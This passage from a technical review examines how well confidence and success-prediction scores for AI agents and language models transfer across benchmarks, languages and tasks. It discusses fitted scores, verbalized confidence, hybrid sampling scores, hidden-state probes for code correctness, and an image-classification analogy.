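| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.816 | 0.792 | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.031 | 0.504 |
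| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.665 | 0.689 | 0.055 | 0.028 |

The score transferred well from SimpleQA to HotpotQA and from either of these to StrategyQA. On HLE, the transferred score ranked runs as well as one fitted on HLE, but its calibration error was 16 times as high.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to a change in reasoning, from choosing among options to producing an open answer. A difference in success rates could also explain it. The score fitted on HLE was well calibrated and had a Brier score of 0.090, which suggests that the agent succeeded on only about 10% of questions. A score fitted on easier questions would then be far too high on HLE. If every transferred score was too high by 0.504, the Brier score would rise by $0.504^2=0.254$, and the actual rise was 0.259. A constant offset would therefore account for nearly all of the rise, and a developer could correct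 much of it with a small labelled sample, since fifty runs would estimate the success rate with a standard error of about 0.04.

The type of correction matters too. Temperature scaling, which divides a score's log-odds by a fitted constant, reduced the calibration error of last-step likelihood on HLE only from 0.686 to 0.436. It cannot lower a score above 0.5 to below 0.5, so an error of about 0.4 remains when only 10% of runs succeed.

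On GPQA, both ranking and calibration got worse. The transferred score had an AUROC of 0.629, below the 0.649 of plain token likelihood averaged over the run, so it lost its advantage. The version that kept all 48 features scored 0.587, below verbalized confidence. Judging by the fitted weights, the useful features were spread over the whole run on SimpleQA but came mostly from the first and last steps on GPQA, so weights fitted on SimpleQA may have emphasized the wrong features.

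Zhang and colleagues argue that conditioning on more features can only reduce the lowest achievable error. That holds when the relation between features and success stays the same. If that relation changes, each extra feature adds another weight that may be wrong, as does each signal added to a hybrid.

Similarity between benchmarks also didn't reliably predict transfer. In a two-dimensional map of the features, MATH500 and HLE were close to MMLU-Pro, yet the score transferred better to StrategyQA, which belongs to a different group of tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a shared short-answer format may have helped.

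### Fitting on many tasks at once

Fitting the weights on a wider range of tasks might make them more general. Zhang and colleagues fitted them on all seven question benchmarks combined, then tested them on GAIA, their most agent-like test. Its 165 tasks need planning, several tools, and work with documents and websites.

| Score | AUROC on GAIA | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
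| Token likelihood, last step | 0.607 | 0.382 | 0.375 |
| Fitted on knowledge questions | 0.620 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
| Fitted on reasoning questions | 0.619 | 0.258 | 0.268 |
| Fitted on all seven benchmarks | 0.647 | 0.118 | 0.245 |
| Fitted on GAIA | 0.686 | 0.142 | 0.233 |

Pooling improved both ranking and calibration compared with fitting on one group of tasks. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the pooled score had the lowest calibration error, lower even than the score fitted on GAIA, and they see it as a possible universal reliability layer for agents. But the pooled score's Brier score was barely better than that of a constant score of 0.5, which is 0.25 whatever the success rate, and both scores fitted on a single group of tasks were worse.

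The score fitted on GAIA still ranked runs best, although it was fitted on at most about 130 runs and the pool had more than 3,000. A modest number of labelled runs from the new setting can therefore help ranking more than many runs from elsewhere.

The GAIA results don't include verbalized confidence, and none of these tests includes sampling agreement. The tests also change the questions rather than swapping tools on the same task. The pooled score was somewhat better than last-step token likelihood on unfamiliar agent tasks, but we don't know how it would compare with a hybrid, or how a misleading new tool would affect either.

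### A hybrid score in a reasoning model

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested a simple hybrid on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, reasoned in text and took no actions, so this is not evidence about agents. They trained it on maths problems with a method called RLCR. Each reply earned a reward based on its correctness $z$ (1 or 0) and its stated confidence $c$:

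$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

They then tested it on eight sets of maths problems (in distribution) and eight sets of other questions (out of distribution), including trivia, reading comprehension and logic. For the score they call "self-consistency", they sampled four replies to each question, or 32 for one maths competition, and took the most common answer. That answer's confidence score is the average confidence the model stated in the replies that gave it.

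This hybrid score uses agreement to choose the answer, then averages the confidence stated by the samples that gave that answer. Despite its name, it ignores the size of the majority, which Del and colleagues' combined score includes. If 7 of 10 samples predict a refund with an average stated confidence of 0.95, the score is 0.95, the same as if all ten had predicted a refund with that average confidence.

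The results below are for the model after RLCR and before Wang and colleagues added their own training method. All measures are out of 100.

| Measure | Verbalized, maths | Hybrid, maths | Verbalized, other questions | Hybrid, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.33 | 70.86 | 43.96 | 44.83 |
| AUROC | 82.36 | 85.36 | 69.38 | 70.83 |
| Calibration error | 14.46 | 17.62 | 31.17 | 30.53 |

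Outside maths, the hybrid's accuracy, ranking and calibration were all much worse. It still ranked answers better than verbalized confidence did, but its lead fell from 3.0 points to 1.5. On maths, its calibration error was 3.2 points higher than that of verbalized confidence, but elsewhere the two errors were about the same.

Even the hybrid's small lead may not come from a better error signal. The hybrid was tested on majority answers, while verbalized confidence was tested on individual replies, and on maths the majority answers were right more often. The hybrid also had at least four samples for each answer it scored. A fairer comparison would test both methods on the same answers.

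The drop isn't entirely due to training on maths, because the model's verbalized confidence was already worse at ranking answers to the other questions before any training, with an AUROC of 65.7 compared with 71.9 on maths. RLCR raised AUROC by 10.5 points on maths and 3.7 on the other questions, so about a third of the ranking gain carried over. More of the calibration gain carried over, with calibration error falling by 19.9 points on maths and 15.8 on the other questions.

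### Why stated confidence follows accuracy poorly

The model's stated confidence can change little when tasks get much harder, even within maths. Accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower. An agent with a fixed confidence threshold would therefore accept many more wrong predictions on the harder tasks.

Wang and colleagues trace this to the model's habits before reinforcement learning. Fewer than 5% of its replies stated a confidence below 0.5. Suppose the model can state one of several confidence values, and states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. If $u_i$ is the expected reward for that value and $J$ the average reward, then training changes the model's preference for the value (its logit, $\eta_i$) in proportion to

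$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

If the model hardly ever states 0.3, $\pi_i$ is close to zero, so training barely increases its use of 0.3, even on questions where 0.3 would get the highest reward. After RLCR, the model still gave one of its three most common confidence values in about two thirds of its replies outside maths.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The target confidence for each sampled reply is the average of its correctness (1 or 0) and the share of the model's replies to that question that were right. They chose replies so that low, middle and high targets were equally common. With CalibSFT, the hybrid's calibration error fell to 9.67 on maths and 18.19 on other questions, and its AUROC rose to 87.64 and 72.51. Its lead over verbalized confidence was then 1.3 points on maths and 1.2 on other questions, so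 the hybrid added less on maths once verbalized confidence had improved.

On the other questions, fine-tuning without the later reinforcement learning reduced the calibration error of verbalized confidence from 46.94 to 25.49 but worsened its ranking, lowering AUROC from 65.71 to 61.20.

### Code in another language or benchmark

Judging whether a program will pass its tests is closer to outcome prediction than answering a trivia question is, because running the program gives the answer. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) studied this task in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* with two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs per problem and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on each program. The models did not act as agents, but the study examines signals similar to P(True) and sampling agreement under controlled changes.

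Campos and colleagues predicted both whether a program was correct and whether the model's verdict on it was correct. They compared the probability of the model's yes-or-no answer with classifiers trained on its hidden states. The plain probe uses the full hidden state, while the "value probe" uses a small part of it that can change the model's answer when copied from one case into another. The table gives average AUROCs when the classifiers were trained and tested on the same language, and when they were trained on one of Python, C++ and Java and tested on another.

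| Model and target | Yes/no probability, same → other | Plain probe, same → other | Value probe, same → other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, program | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.861 → 0.810 |
| gpt-oss, program | 0.696 → 0.691 | 0.859 → 0.693 | 0.846 → 0.666 |
| Qwen3-Coder, verdict | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.758 → 0.728 |
| gpt-oss, verdict | 0.542 → 0.536 | 0.774 → 0.668 | 0.713 → 0.646 |

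On gpt-oss's programs, the plain probe lost its entire 0.16 lead over the yes-or-no probability. On Qwen3-Coder's programs, its lead shrank from 0.12 to 0.035 and was no longer statistically significant. The value probe held up better on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, where it led the best ordinary method by 0.04, but it had no such lead on gpt-oss's.

The yes-or-no probability looks stable largely because of how the comparison works. Only its temperature setting is fitted to a training language, so both averages cover nearly the same scores on the same three languages. Its AUROC for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts varied across those languages, from about 0.61 on Python to 0.69 on Java. A score without fitted weights can't get worse because of weights that no longer suit the task, but it can still be weaker in a new domain.

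Changing the benchmark hurt verdict prediction more. LiveCodeBench has algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use software libraries. Classifiers trained on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts for the puzzles had AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.49 on the practical tasks, slightly worse than guessing. Predictions of program correctness transferred better, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.66, about the same as classifiers trained on the practical tasks. Transfer results for one prediction target therefore may not hold for another, even with the same model and programs.

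### Hard problems and bad programs

The classifiers mostly learned which problems were hard. Campos and colleagues showed this by computing AUROC using only pairs of programs written for the same problem. Under language shift, their methods scored 0.58 to 0.64 on program correctness by this measure, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 with all problems pooled. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem ranked programs as well as one given the finished program (0.891 against 0.886 within the same language).

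Hathidara's training had a similar result on ALFWorld. The agent got better at recognizing hard tasks, but not clearly better at telling successful attempts from failed ones. A new tool could also change which requests are hard for the booking agent.

Agreement between samples had no consistent advantage over the probability of "yes". Campos and colleagues measured agreement with EigenScore, which treats a wide spread in the hidden states from several generated programs as disagreement. They tested how well EigenScore and the probability of "yes", averaged over the same programs, each predicted whether at least half of the programs for a problem would pass.

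| Model and benchmark | AUROC, EigenScore | AUROC, probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.504 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.658 | 0.670 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 0.660 | 0.698 |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 0.518 | 0.677 |

EigenScore was near chance for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench and for gpt-oss on BigCodeBench. It gave a modest but useful signal for gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench, so its usefulness with one model did not carry over to the other, even on the same problems.

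This study is weaker evidence about sampling agreement as defined for outcome predictions, because EigenScore compares internal states rather than what the programs do. It can rate two programs as very different even when they print the same result. Grouping samples by predicted output might work better, but the study does not test that.

### An analogy from image classification

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, asked a similar question about image classifiers. They did not study agents or language models, so their work can suggest what to test there but can't predict the results. They made six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation or added noise, and measured whether the predicted label and its probability stayed stable. This is loosely like rewording a customer's request and checking whether the agent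 still predicts a refund.

On unaltered images, this consistency score signaled errors less well than the probability of the predicted class. For one large group of models, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the class probability. Adding label stability to a model that already used the class probability and the top class's lead over the next changed AUROC by only 0.001.

Kalita and Singh explain the redundancy with a bound. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the model's two highest class scores before the softmax, and $\Delta$ the change in all its class scores when the image changes. The label can flip only if

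$$\gamma\le\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

A flip therefore mostly shows that the two classes were already close, which the original output also shows. Consistency can add information about errors only if wrong predictions move more than right ones with the same original output. On unaltered images, they hardly did. Among images with similar gaps between the two classes, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

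Consistency helped when noise had corrupted the images, and it helped more where the classifier's confidence was more inflated. But this gain didn't carry over to kinds of corruption absent from the training examples, so a developer would need labelled examples of the particular corruption to rely on it. If the analogy holds, using agreement to correct inflated confidence about a new booking tool would require labelled predictions for that tool.
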